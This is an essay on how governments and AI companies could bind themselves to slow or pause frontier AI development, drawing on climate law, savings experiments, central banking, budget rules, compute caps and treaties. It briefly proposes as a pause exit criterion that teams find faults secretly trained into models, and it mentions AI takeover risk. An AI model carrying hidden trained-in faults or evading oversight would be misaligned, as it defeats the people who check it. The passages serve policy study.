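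Most governments have chosen advisers instead. More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. The Bank of England chooses how to meet an inflation target that the government sets, whereas Britain's climate committee advises on the emissions target and leaves ministers to choose how to meet it. Tom Hale of Oxford University, quoted by Climate Councils, argues that trustees with "real decision-making power" would be a stronger tool. Such trustees would also be harder to justify to voters who disagreed with them, since choosing who pays for lower emissions is more political than choosing an interest rate.

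Denmark gives its advisers somewhat more influence without letting them decide. If they find that planned policies will miss a target, a "duty to act" requires the government to show how it will close the gap (LSE, *Submission to the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe*, 2026). Danish parties also negotiate long-term energy agreements. These suit Denmark because its governments usually need several parties' support, so a future government is likely to include some of the parties that signed.

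The EU considered an independent authority for its carbon market, where power stations and factories must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit and the EU limits the number of allowances. After the financial crisis, companies had far more allowances than they needed and the price collapsed. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) examined the debate about delegating the market's governance. Instead of creating an authority, the EU adopted an automatic rule in 2015, the market stability reserve, which started in 2019. The reserve holds back some allowances from auction when more than 833 million unused allowances are in circulation, and releases some when there are fewer than 400 million.

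This trigger is well designed because it depends on a published count, so ministers do not have to make an unpopular decision each year. The allowance price roughly tripled during 2018, before the reserve had withdrawn any allowances. Companies seem to have believed the rule would be followed, although the EU's decision to lower the overall limit faster may also have raised the price.

But the EU's legislators can still change the market to serve other goals. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they brought forward sales of allowances to help raise €20 billion for replacing Russian gas. They also postponed a second carbon market, for road fuel and heating, from 2027 to 2028. The second market would have raised households' bills directly, whereas the reserve only adjusted a market that most voters had never heard of.

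### Making a reversal a breach of contract

A contract for difference gives a wind farm a fixed price for its electricity. If the contract price is £80 per megawatt-hour, the owner receives a £30 top-up when the market price is £50 and pays back £20 when it is £100. British contracts have usually lasted 15 years. Electricity suppliers fund the top-ups and pass the cost on to their customers.

The contract protects the owner and also removes much of the government's temptation to cut the carbon tax. If a later government cuts the tax and the market price falls by £10, the top-up rises by £10, so customers save nothing on that wind farm's electricity.

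Parliament created these contracts in its 2013 reform of the electricity market. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) report that the committee's recommendations were key in shaping the reform. The Climate Change Act may therefore have had some of its most durable effects indirectly, by leading to contracts that are harder to break than the targets.

The contracts protect only companies that already have them. In 2015, the British government shut new onshore wind farms out of the auctions for several years but did not cancel existing contracts. Companies can also exploit loose terms. When electricity prices soared in 2022, several new wind farms delayed the start of their contracts, as the terms allowed, and sold their electricity at the market price.

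Spain's solar subsidies show why the legal form of a commitment matters. Spain promised solar plants generous prices through regulations instead of individual contracts. Hirth argues that guaranteed prices of this kind can solve the time-inconsistency problem, and they did get the plants built. After the financial crisis, however, the government cut payments to existing plants. Investors won more than €1 billion in international arbitration, but Spain has resisted paying most of it.

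British contracts could face a similar test. In July 2025, Richard Tice of Reform UK warned wind developers that his party would try to strike down contracts from the next auction. Developers still bid, and won contracts for a record amount of offshore wind. They apparently thought Reform would lose, or that a government would find it too expensive to break contracts with companies whose money it needed for other projects.

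### What carries over to AI

A carbon budget works partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. No such unit exists for the danger of an AI model. Computing power is the nearest substitute, but researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount, so a fixed cap would become less strict over time. Carbon accounting is also disputed, as with the 300 million tonnes, but a government that wanted to meet an AI target on paper would have much more room to redefine the target.

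Setting limits 12 years ahead would make little sense for AI. If capabilities doubled every six months, such a limit would have to allow for 24 doublings, or growth by a factor of almost 17 million, compared with one doubling for a limit set six months ahead. Short interim limits would also let a government use new information without reopening the whole commitment.

The British procedure would be far too slow for AI. The committee published its advice on the seventh budget in February 2025, and the Commons voted 16 months later. At the same rate of doubling, AI capabilities would have grown more than sixfold in that time. An adviser on AI would need to report within weeks, and its limit might have to apply provisionally while legislators decided whether to change it.

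The shorter timescale is an advantage, because a promise made in 2026 for 2029 has to survive only one or two elections, while the Climate Change Act may face about ten before 2050. If each election brought a 10 per cent chance of repeal, a promise would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving one election and a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten.

Lapses in AI commitments may be harder to make up for, however. A five-year carbon budget lets a country make up for a cold winter by emitting less later, and Australia could adopt new climate policies after it repealed its carbon price. But a company that trains a dangerous model cannot undo the harm by training less the following year. Interim limits are useful practice, but a government may be most tempted to waive the most important one. If one model proves decisive, a government could meet five limits in a row and still lose most of the benefit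 by waiving the sixth.

Contracts like those used in climate policy would only partly work for a halt to AI training. A wind farm's owner has electricity to sell and so wants the policy to continue, whereas an AI company usually earns less during a halt. A government could make preparing for a halt less risky by promising to reimburse companies for their preparations if it cancelled the halt. But companies might then lobby for cancellation, since they would get their money back and could resume training. Inspection contracts that start with the halt do not create this incentive.

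A duty to explain would be the easiest part of climate law to copy. It does not need a perfect measure of danger, and it can force ministers to address a subject they would rather ignore. An AI law could require the government to publish a response within 30 days of an adviser finding that a model had passed an interim limit. The British committee has repeatedly pointed out gaps in climate policy that ministers then left open, so the law should also specify what happens if the response is late or inadequate. For example, it could require the company to suspend further training of that model until the government has answered.

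## How tightly a commitment should bind

A law that automatically suspends training is hard for ministers to evade, but it would delay training that turned out to be harmless. Researchers have studied this trade-off by offering people ways to bind themselves, and economists have worked out how much freedom a rule should leave.

### Experiments with people who bind themselves

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, yet 28 per cent opened one. After a year, average balances among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group, though this was only about $8 each. Half of those who opened an account never added to their first deposit. A third group received only a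 visit encouraging them to save. Average savings did not grow significantly more among people offered the locked account than in this group, though they were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract on smokers in the same region. Smokers paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back. If they failed, the bank gave it to charity. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 11 per cent signed, and they put in an average of about 550 pesos, or a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test.

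The offer still raised the share of people who passed a surprise test after 12 months by an estimated 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. That is surprisingly large, because in the biggest wave of the experiment only about 9 of the 515 people offered a contract (less than 2 per cent) had signed it and then passed the later test. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer may have encouraged even people who did not sign. The estimate may also be too high.

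Save More Tomorrow, a pension plan that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, binds people much less. At the first company to try it, an adviser offered it to employees who had refused to start saving more right away. Of these, 78 per cent agreed to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions. Ashraf and colleagues report that members' savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of income over 40 months. Giné and colleagues do not count the plan as a binding commitment, because a member can undo it with a single form. Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees at random, so some of the rise may reflect who chose to join.

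The plan is an encouraging precedent for a deferred pause, since people who would not act now agreed to act later and mostly did. But it took money from pay rises, so members never saw their pay fall, and they stayed enrolled unless they opted out. A pause would reduce companies' existing income, and they would have lobbyists to press for its cancellation.

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) tested a savings account in the Philippines that let people choose their own penalty. Savers agreed to make a deposit every week or fortnight, and anyone who fell three deposits behind paid the penalty to charity. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent took it. Four-fifths of them chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, and 55 per cent defaulted, at a cost of about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after the account opened, so bad luck probably doesn't explain most of them.

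The account still raised average savings by about three times as much as a locked account John also tested. It helped a minority a lot, but most people who signed up lost money. John attributes the losses to people recognising only part of their present bias and so expecting a small penalty to be enough. Those who seemed to recognise more of it were less likely to sign up, but chose higher penalties when they did.

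Most people also failed to follow through in several similar studies that John reviews. In one exception, data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their day's pay if they missed a target, and they met the target 97 per cent of the time. The researchers set the large penalty, but the workers chose modest targets. A government might likewise do better to promise a short pause with a heavy penalty than a long one with a light penalty.

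### Why few people, or governments, ask to be bound

People buy far fewer commitment devices than one would expect if they are present-biased. *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) attributes the low demand to four things. People want to stay flexible if the value of their time varies a lot from day to day. They have little reason to bind themselves if delay does little harm, or if they do not expect to delay. The device may also be expensive. With realistic numbers, these drawbacks often outweigh the expected benefits, so Laibson treats demand for commitment as a special case.

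Governments probably have four reasons not to bind themselves to an AI pause. The case for a pause could change with the next model, each month's delay in acting seems harmless, ministers trust themselves to act later, and a binding law uses up political support. A government's refusal to bind itself is therefore weak evidence that it is insincere.

Partial naivety about present bias may be worse than either complete naivety or full awareness. In the earlier example, a government with a β of 0.6 needed a political penalty worth just over 2 on the day to make it pause. Suppose its ministers expect their β to be 0.7 and so write a penalty of only 0.7 into the law. That is too small, so they incur the penalty and still don't pause. If they expected a β of 0.76, they would see no need for a penalty and would still fail to pause, but without incurring one.

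Ministers are therefore poor judges of how large their own penalty should be. A legislature could set a minimum, but John's model implies that this helps only if the minimum is high enough to make governments keep the commitment, or to deter those that would break it anyway from making it. A lower minimum only increases the penalty for governments that fail.

A government can end up bound without recognising its bias. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that naive people may join restrictive organisations because existing members have done well. Ministers could likewise copy another country's rules because that country has done well.

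### A minimum standard with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, look for the best rule for someone who expects both to be tempted and to learn something useful. The rule could specify what to do in each case if outsiders could verify the new information, but when only the decision-maker can see it, the rule can only remove options. They find that the best rule includes a minimum, such as a lowest permitted level of saving.

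Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government divides 100 units of computing power each year between making AI more capable, which pays off now, and making it safer, which pays off later. Both have diminishing (logarithmic) benefits. Capability is worth θ times as much as safety. Only ministers can observe θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.75.

- In advance, the government would like to spend between 40 and 67 units on safety, depending on θ.
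- Left free on the day, it spends between 33 and 60.
- The best rule requires at least 45 and lets ministers choose anything above that.

Ministers never have a good reason to spend less than 40 units on safety, because even the highest possible θ would justify 40. The best minimum is somewhat higher. It starts to bind at the value of θ that, divided by β, equals the average of all higher values of θ. Here that value is 0.9, since 0.9 ÷ 0.75 is 1.2, the average of the values between 0.9 and 1.5. The minimum therefore binds 60 per cent of the time. When capability is most valuable, the minimum is about 5 units too high, but without it ministers would spend 7 too few.

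A minimum is the whole of the best rule only if high values of θ do not become unlikely too quickly. If f is the probability density of θ, the condition is

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every θ up to the point where the minimum binds. With β at 0.75, the right-hand side is −5, so a value 1 per cent higher can be at most about 5 per cent less likely. The example passes easily because all its values are equally likely. If the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, perhaps one that also forbids some of the middling choices. The weaker the bias, the easier the condition is to meet and the lower the best minimum.

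Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to constitutions that cap public spending. In AI policy, it supports minimum standards of testing and security that ministers can exceed but not waive. This argument assumes, however, that ministers always lean towards too little safety. If they were instead tempted to restrict AI for quick relief from job losses, the country would need a limit on restrictions.

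The basic model also treats each year's circumstances as unrelated to the last. This does not suit AI, where a danger that is high this year will probably be high next year. Halac and Yared study government budgets when circumstances persist from year to year, so that what a government says about its circumstances this year also affects what others should expect next year. In their model, the best rule depends on what has happened before and can allow looser limits after a period of high need. An AI law like this might give a government more freedom after a run of reassuring years, but ministers would then have another reason to describe each year as reassuring.

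### A pause with a costly exit

A minimum works less well for an all-or-nothing pause. Take the government with a β of 0.6 again, and suppose a pause costs 10. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, the pause avoids 14 units of harm a year later, or 13.3 after ordinary discounting. If the danger is low, it avoids just 4 units, or 3.8 after discounting. Ministers will know which is true when they decide whether to pause, but nobody else will be able to check.

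When the day comes to pause, ministers value the avoided harm at 7.98 if the danger is high and 2.28 if it is low. Both values are less than the 10 they lose by pausing, so they never pause if they are free to choose. A rigid law makes them pause in both cases. A third option is to let them cancel the pause for a fee of 2.1. If the danger is high, pausing leaves them worse off by 2.02, which is less than the fee, so they pause. If it is low, pausing would leave them worse off by 7.72, so they pay the fee and cancel the pause.

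The table gives the value of each rule as the government would judge it in advance, leaving out discounting up to the start date.

| Rule | High danger | Low danger | Average if both are equally likely | Average if high danger is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0 (no pause) | 0 (no pause) | 0 | 0 |
| Rigid pause | 3.3 | −6.2 | −1.45 | 1.40 |
| Pause with an exit fee of 2.1 | 3.3 | −2.1 (cancels) | 0.60 | 2.22 |
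| Pause with an exit fee of 0.7 | −0.7 (cancels) | −0.7 (cancels) | −0.70 | −0.70 |

At even odds of high danger, the rigid pause is worse than no commitment, and the fee of 2.1 is better than both. If the chance of high danger were below about 39 per cent, it would be best to leave ministers free to choose. The last row shows the mistake that partly naive ministers would make.

Ministers could set a higher fee in case they have underestimated their own present bias. A fee of 3 would work even if β were as low as 0.53, but at even odds it would reduce the value of the rule from 0.60 to 0.15, because ministers would pay more whenever they were right to cancel. A penalty that hurt ministers without hurting the country, such as having to resign, would avoid most of this loss. A reliable public test of the danger would too, because the law could then order a pause only when the danger was high.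 That rule would be worth 1.65 at even odds.

Economists call an exit fee money burning, a deliberate waste that makes people reveal what they know. Ambrus and Egorov show in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* that the best rule sometimes needs money burning when there are only two possible states, correcting Amador and colleagues' original conclusion that it never does.

Exits can also depend on evidence instead of a fee. Both Philippine savings experiments let clients out of their accounts after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. In the first experiment, clients with the locked account had to provide a hospital bill, death certificate or official letter. Nobody used these exits in the first six months of either study. A pause could end early if inspectors confirmed that a rival state had broken an agreement, though a government would have much more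 to gain from interpreting such a clause loosely than a saver with a few hundred pesos would.

### The risk that a pause never ends

A pause that starts as a mistake, or becomes one, may be hard to lift. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months. They never reopened, and that summer the government passed a law to close all the others. But scientists who halted certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 agreed to resume most of them the next year, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In 2014 the American government paused funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause three years later and introduced a new review process.

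The gene-splicing and virus pauses ended when something was ready to replace them. An AI pause might have no obvious replacement, because nobody can prove that a model will never misbehave. Chips and research ideas would also accumulate during a long pause, so a government might fear a sudden jump in capabilities if it lifted the limits. It could reduce that risk by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

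Exit criteria, the conditions for ending a pause, are the most direct protection. In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause, Hahn asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development resumed, how well people would need to understand the inside of a model, and who would verify it (*Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). Without such criteria, Hahn wrote, a pause is "merely a deferral".

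How strict the criteria for ending a pause are matters as much as having them. The pause might last for ever if a company had to prove that its model was safe, or end at once if the model only had to pass a week of routine tests. A more useful criterion might be that independent teams can find nine out of ten faults that other researchers have secretly trained into models. People could argue about whether this was the right test, but they would know whether the teams had passed it. Like a trigger, the criterion would need to be fixed in advance, or a reluctant government could lower it as soon as the pause began to hurt.

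A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes an accidental permanent ban much less likely, but it also lets a present-biased government end the pause by doing nothing. In the high-danger case above, a government will let the pause lapse if it votes on renewal the day the pause expires, but will renew it if it votes a year earlier. The legislature should therefore vote well before the expiry date, although it will know less about the danger then.

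### Whether one government may bind the next

The savers and smokers chose their contracts and risked only their own money. A pause would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as AI workers who lose their jobs and patients who wait longer for a treatment that better models might have helped discover.

The theory of commitment cannot be used to decide whether this is fair, because its standard is the rule-maker's preferences, whether the rule restrains the rule-maker or somebody else. Amador and colleagues use the same equations for a parent who sets a minimum amount of schooling for a child who would prefer more leisure. A rule that is optimal for the ministers of 2026 may be just a nuisance to a government elected in 2028 because voters want faster AI.

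One reply is that ordinary laws also bind people who voted against them, and that a government can compensate those who lose most. Another is that AI development also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. Both replies are reasonable, but they are stronger arguments for a pause that voters can overturn than for one they cannot.

The objection that later voters have a right to decide for themselves is old. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people also inherit benefits from earlier generations, and that property and contracts would be insecure if laws kept expiring. A three-year pause is well within Jefferson's limit, but AI could change so much in three years that voters might reasonably want a say sooner.

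The strongest reason to restrict later voters somewhat is that building AI restricts them too. They can repeal a pause, though they lose the time it took, but they cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, or undo a catastrophe. Ministers who allow such a model in 2026 are therefore also making a decision for the voters of 2029.

This argument has limits. The effects of delay are irreversible for someone who dies before a cure arrives, and a country that gives up a technological lead may never regain it. The argument is much weaker for harms that later governments could repair, such as higher electricity bills. It also counts against a permanent ban, which would take a choice away from later voters too.

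A waiting period would respect later voters while guarding against a hasty reversal. Suppose a new government could cancel the pause by an ordinary vote, but the cancellation took effect only after several months. Cancelling would not spare ministers the immediate losses, so they would be comparing future losses with future harm, much as the government that made the promise did. If they still wanted to cancel, the reason would more likely be a real disagreement with their predecessors than present bias.

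## Institutions that could bind a commitment to slow AI

A required delay before cancelling a pause does little good if a new parliament can abolish both the delay and the pause in one vote. Most proposals for slowing AI have a similar weakness. The table compares eight proposals by what triggers them, who can undo them, what those actors lose by doing so, and how outsiders can check compliance.

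| Device | What sets it off | Who can undo it | What they lose | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | A company applies to train or release a model | The legislature, or whoever appoints the agency's head | Some public trust | Published decisions |
| Waiting period | A company finishes training a better model | The legislature, or the company if the wait is voluntary | Reputation | Audits of which models researchers use |
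| Cap on computing power for research | Nothing, because it always applies | The legislature, or the company if the cap is voluntary | Reputation | Audited records of chip use |
| Bond | An arbiter finds a breach | The company and the beneficiary, if both agree | The deposit | The arbiter's ruling |
| Liability | Somebody suffers harm and sues | The legislature | Support from likely victims | Court records |
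| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, because they are always present | The company, unless a law requires them | Reputation | The evaluators' reports |
| Trust that elects directors | The trustees' judgement | Depends on the company's charter | Reputation, and perhaps staff | Board appointments |
| Treaty | A government ratifies it | Any member that gives notice | Other members' restraint, and perhaps trade | Inspections and intelligence |

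### Giving the decision to someone stricter

A government that expects to be tempted can hand the decision to someone who will be tempted less. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff worked out how much less tempted that person should be. In the earlier inflation example, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth 4 units. Suppose instead that it is worth 2 in a normal year and 6 in a recession, that both are equally likely, and that the central banker learns which kind of year it is only after people have formed their expectations. The harm from inflation is still the square of its rate.

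| Weight the central banker gives to inflation's harm, compared with the public | Inflation in a normal year and in a recession | Average score for the public |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% and 3% | −3.00 |
| Twice as much | 0.5% and 1.5% | −0.25 |
| Five times as much | 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.20 |
| Infinitely more | 0% and 0% | 0 |

A central banker who cares only about inflation never helps in a recession. The best central banker in this example weighs inflation five times as heavily as the public does and outperforms a strict rule of zero inflation.

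Delegation could also replace the exit fee in the earlier pause example, where a pause cost 10 and ministers valued the harm it avoided at 7.98 if the danger was high and 2.28 if it was low. An official who gave that harm between 1.3 and 4.3 times as much weight as the ministers did would pause only when the danger was high. This would work as well as a reliable public test of the danger, and better than the fee. The range is wide, so the government would not need to find someone who gave the harm one exact weight.

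The evidence from central banks is encouraging but disputed. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen replied that a powerful financial industry, which dislikes inflation, might explain both the independence and the low inflation. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that giving central banks independence reduced inflation mainly in countries with moderate limits on politicians. Politicians under weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits had less need for reform.

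Delegation can also fail when a politician controls appointments. Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Erdoğan replaced its governor in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed an AI regulator modelled on the agency that certifies American aircraft. Outside experts would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. By November, according to a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. Lifland expects huge problems with this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

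The default when an agency fails to decide may matter as much as the agency's formal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which a federal centre would test every frontier model but could not block its release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. A reluctant government could then weaken the rule by understaffing the centre, without repealing anything. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

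An agency also needs a clear rule about whom it licenses. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because companies can estimate it beforehand and inspectors can verify it afterwards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies instead of models, perhaps those whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set amount. A company would find it harder to avoid that threshold by training more efficiently.

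An AI agency would be harder to judge than a central bank, because nobody can observe the catastrophes it prevented, whereas anyone can look up the inflation rate. Voters might not notice if the agency was too strict or too lenient, which is a good reason to let elected politicians overrule it in public. Britain's Treasury, for example, can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme circumstances, but it needs Parliament's approval within 28 days, and the orders expire after three months.

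### How Congress escaped its own automatic rules

A legislature can try to avoid a difficult decision by writing a rule that takes effect automatically. In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which limited the federal deficit to $172 billion in 1986 and lowered the limit each year until it reached zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the limit, automatic spending cuts would follow.

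The first cuts began in March 1986. That July, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give the decision on cuts to an official it could remove. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office in 1987 and postponed the target of a zero deficit to 1993. In 1990, facing cuts too deep for either party to accept, it replaced the system, and the deficit in 1993 was $255 billion.

The cuts were triggered by a forecast of the deficit, so the government could avoid them by making optimistic assumptions, and the law required no further cuts if the deficit later turned out larger. Congress also moved a military payday into the previous budget year. An AI law that relied on a company's forecast of what its next model could do would invite the same tricks.

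In 1997 Congress adopted a formula for paying doctors under Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, that cut their fees if spending on doctors grew too fast. Fees were cut by about 5 per cent in 2002, but Congress then passed 17 laws over the next 12 years to prevent later cuts. The formula added each skipped cut to the next, so by 2015 doctors faced a cut of 21 per cent. Large majorities in both parties then voted to abolish the formula. A law that made AI companies pause for longer each time ministers waived a pause would have the same flaw, because each waiver would make the next one more tempting.

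Congress did much better at closing military bases. From 1988 to 2005, five commissions drew up lists of closures that would go ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list, and all five took effect. Members could not trade votes to save individual bases, and most of their districts lost nothing. An AI law could similarly let an adviser stop a training run by issuing a finding, unless both houses voted within 30 days to overrule it. This would not bind Congress permanently, though. After 2005, Congress refused the Pentagon's repeated requests for another round of closures.

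### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly better models, and a government agency could lengthen it. American law already imposes a similar delay on large mergers. The merging companies usually have to wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate.

A merger has an obvious closing date, but AI developers improve their models continually, so a company could split a large improvement into several small ones and call none of them significant. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the waiting period, which is why Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect the policy to delay superintelligence by only about four months.

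A cap limits how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what all their chips are doing, classify each job and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to improve capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent, so it can earn money from many of the chips it takes away from research. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves itself very quickly, by a year. They think even that is probably not enough to prevent a takeover by AI.

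Caps are easier to start than waiting periods, because nobody has to decide that a dangerous moment has arrived. A waiting period also begins when a company has just gained a powerful new research tool, so the temptation to break it is greatest at the start. But legislators might set a cap close to what companies already use and schedule it to fall later, which would leave the sacrifice to their successors, as happened with the deficit limits.

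The two policies also slow AI at different times. According to AI Futures Project, caps on how much computing power companies devote to AI research cause most of their delay while AI is less capable, whereas restricting research to older models slows progress more once AI is highly capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) narrowly prefer caps but would combine the two if politics allowed.

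Both depend on records of chip use. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period needs these records, because a company could otherwise use a new model on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede on the proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that the basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, one that reported using 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap.

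Companies could also relabel ordinary research as safety research. AI Futures Project suggests setting a minimum share for safety work and requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would also help its rivals, who could use the published work. However, researchers might avoid studying the company's newest methods, since publication would reveal them.

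A cap could be conditional. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for automated research that carries severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would move resources towards new applications or safer research. This would avoid slowing AI before the danger appeared, but it would bring back arguments about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

### What companies can do to bind themselves

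A company could deposit money with an outside trustee and lose it if an arbiter found that the company had broken a promise to pause. This is the smokers' contract on a much larger scale. If a company would be $5 billion better off breaking the promise, even after considering the danger, the deposit would have to be more than $5 billion. The trustee should return it on the day the pause begins, because a present-biased board would give less weight to money it got back a year later.

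Someone other than the company has to hold the deposit. Many American states let large coal companies guarantee the repair of old mines with their own promises instead of cash or insurance. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. Who receives a forfeited deposit matters too, because the company could ask the recipient to agree to change the terms. A rival company would be hard to persuade, but it would have a reason to falsely accuse the company of breaking its commitment.

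Liability for harm lasts longer than a company's promise because only a legislature or the courts can change it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a company should remain liable for careless harm even if it has complied with AI law. Both think liability alone is not enough. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its whole value, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with present bias because the company would have to pay premiums now for harm that might come years later. Insurance could not cover the largest catastrophes, since insurers cannot pay unlimited sums either.

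Amodei compares the outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He wants evaluators at every frontier company to check that the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

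Like Britain's climate committee, such evaluators can inform outsiders but cannot force anyone to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. A company can also send voluntary evaluators away, though doing so would be a warning.

A company can give some control of its board to people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees met that condition and were due to gain power to elect a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and new shareholders may care less about its original aims. Its shares did rise about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay,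 but one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause.

Formal control of a board may not be enough to enforce a pause. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all the company's employees threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Trustees who ordered a long pause would need enough staff support to survive a similar revolt.

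### Why governments sign treaties that their successors may break

A treaty can restrain a government's successors as well as its foreign rivals. But Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad argued in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020) that politicians who want to be re-elected may prefer a treaty that their opponents would break.

Suppose that complying with a treaty imposes a burden of 10 units on a country, and that the party in power values the result at 7 while the opposition values it at 3. If the penalty for breaking the treaty is 8, both parties would comply, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. If the penalty is 5, only the party in power would comply, and voters who want the country to comply have to re-elect it. Battaglini and Harstad conclude that governments tend to sign treaties that are too ambitious and too weakly enforced. A useful test of an AI treaty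 would therefore be whether its penalties are large enough to make even the signing government's strongest opponents comply.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit, so the ban would stop companies from training models of a size already in use. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, after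 three years, a run at the upper limit could produce a model that would previously have needed 27 times as much computing power.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the draft AI agreement, and both would have to approve any amendment. Neither could weaken the main text on its own, which should help it survive a change of government in Washington. But both would also have to approve each surprise inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, though no country has ever requested one. The AI agreement would rely partly on each country's intelligence agencies and on protected whistleblowers, who might uncover what an inspection would have found.

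### Leaving a treaty

Most arms treaties let a country leave if it gives notice. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in December 2012, shortly before the end of a period whose target it was going to miss. In 2002, the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences after giving the required six months' notice.

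North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a notice period can achieve. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite the sanctions that followed.

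The AI draft would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage or attack the project. But a country that leaves because it wants stronger AI has the least reason to hand over its chips, so in practice this clause depends on the other members' threats. Scher and colleagues also mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. These would work without the departing country's help, but either government might be tempted to use them in an unrelated crisis.

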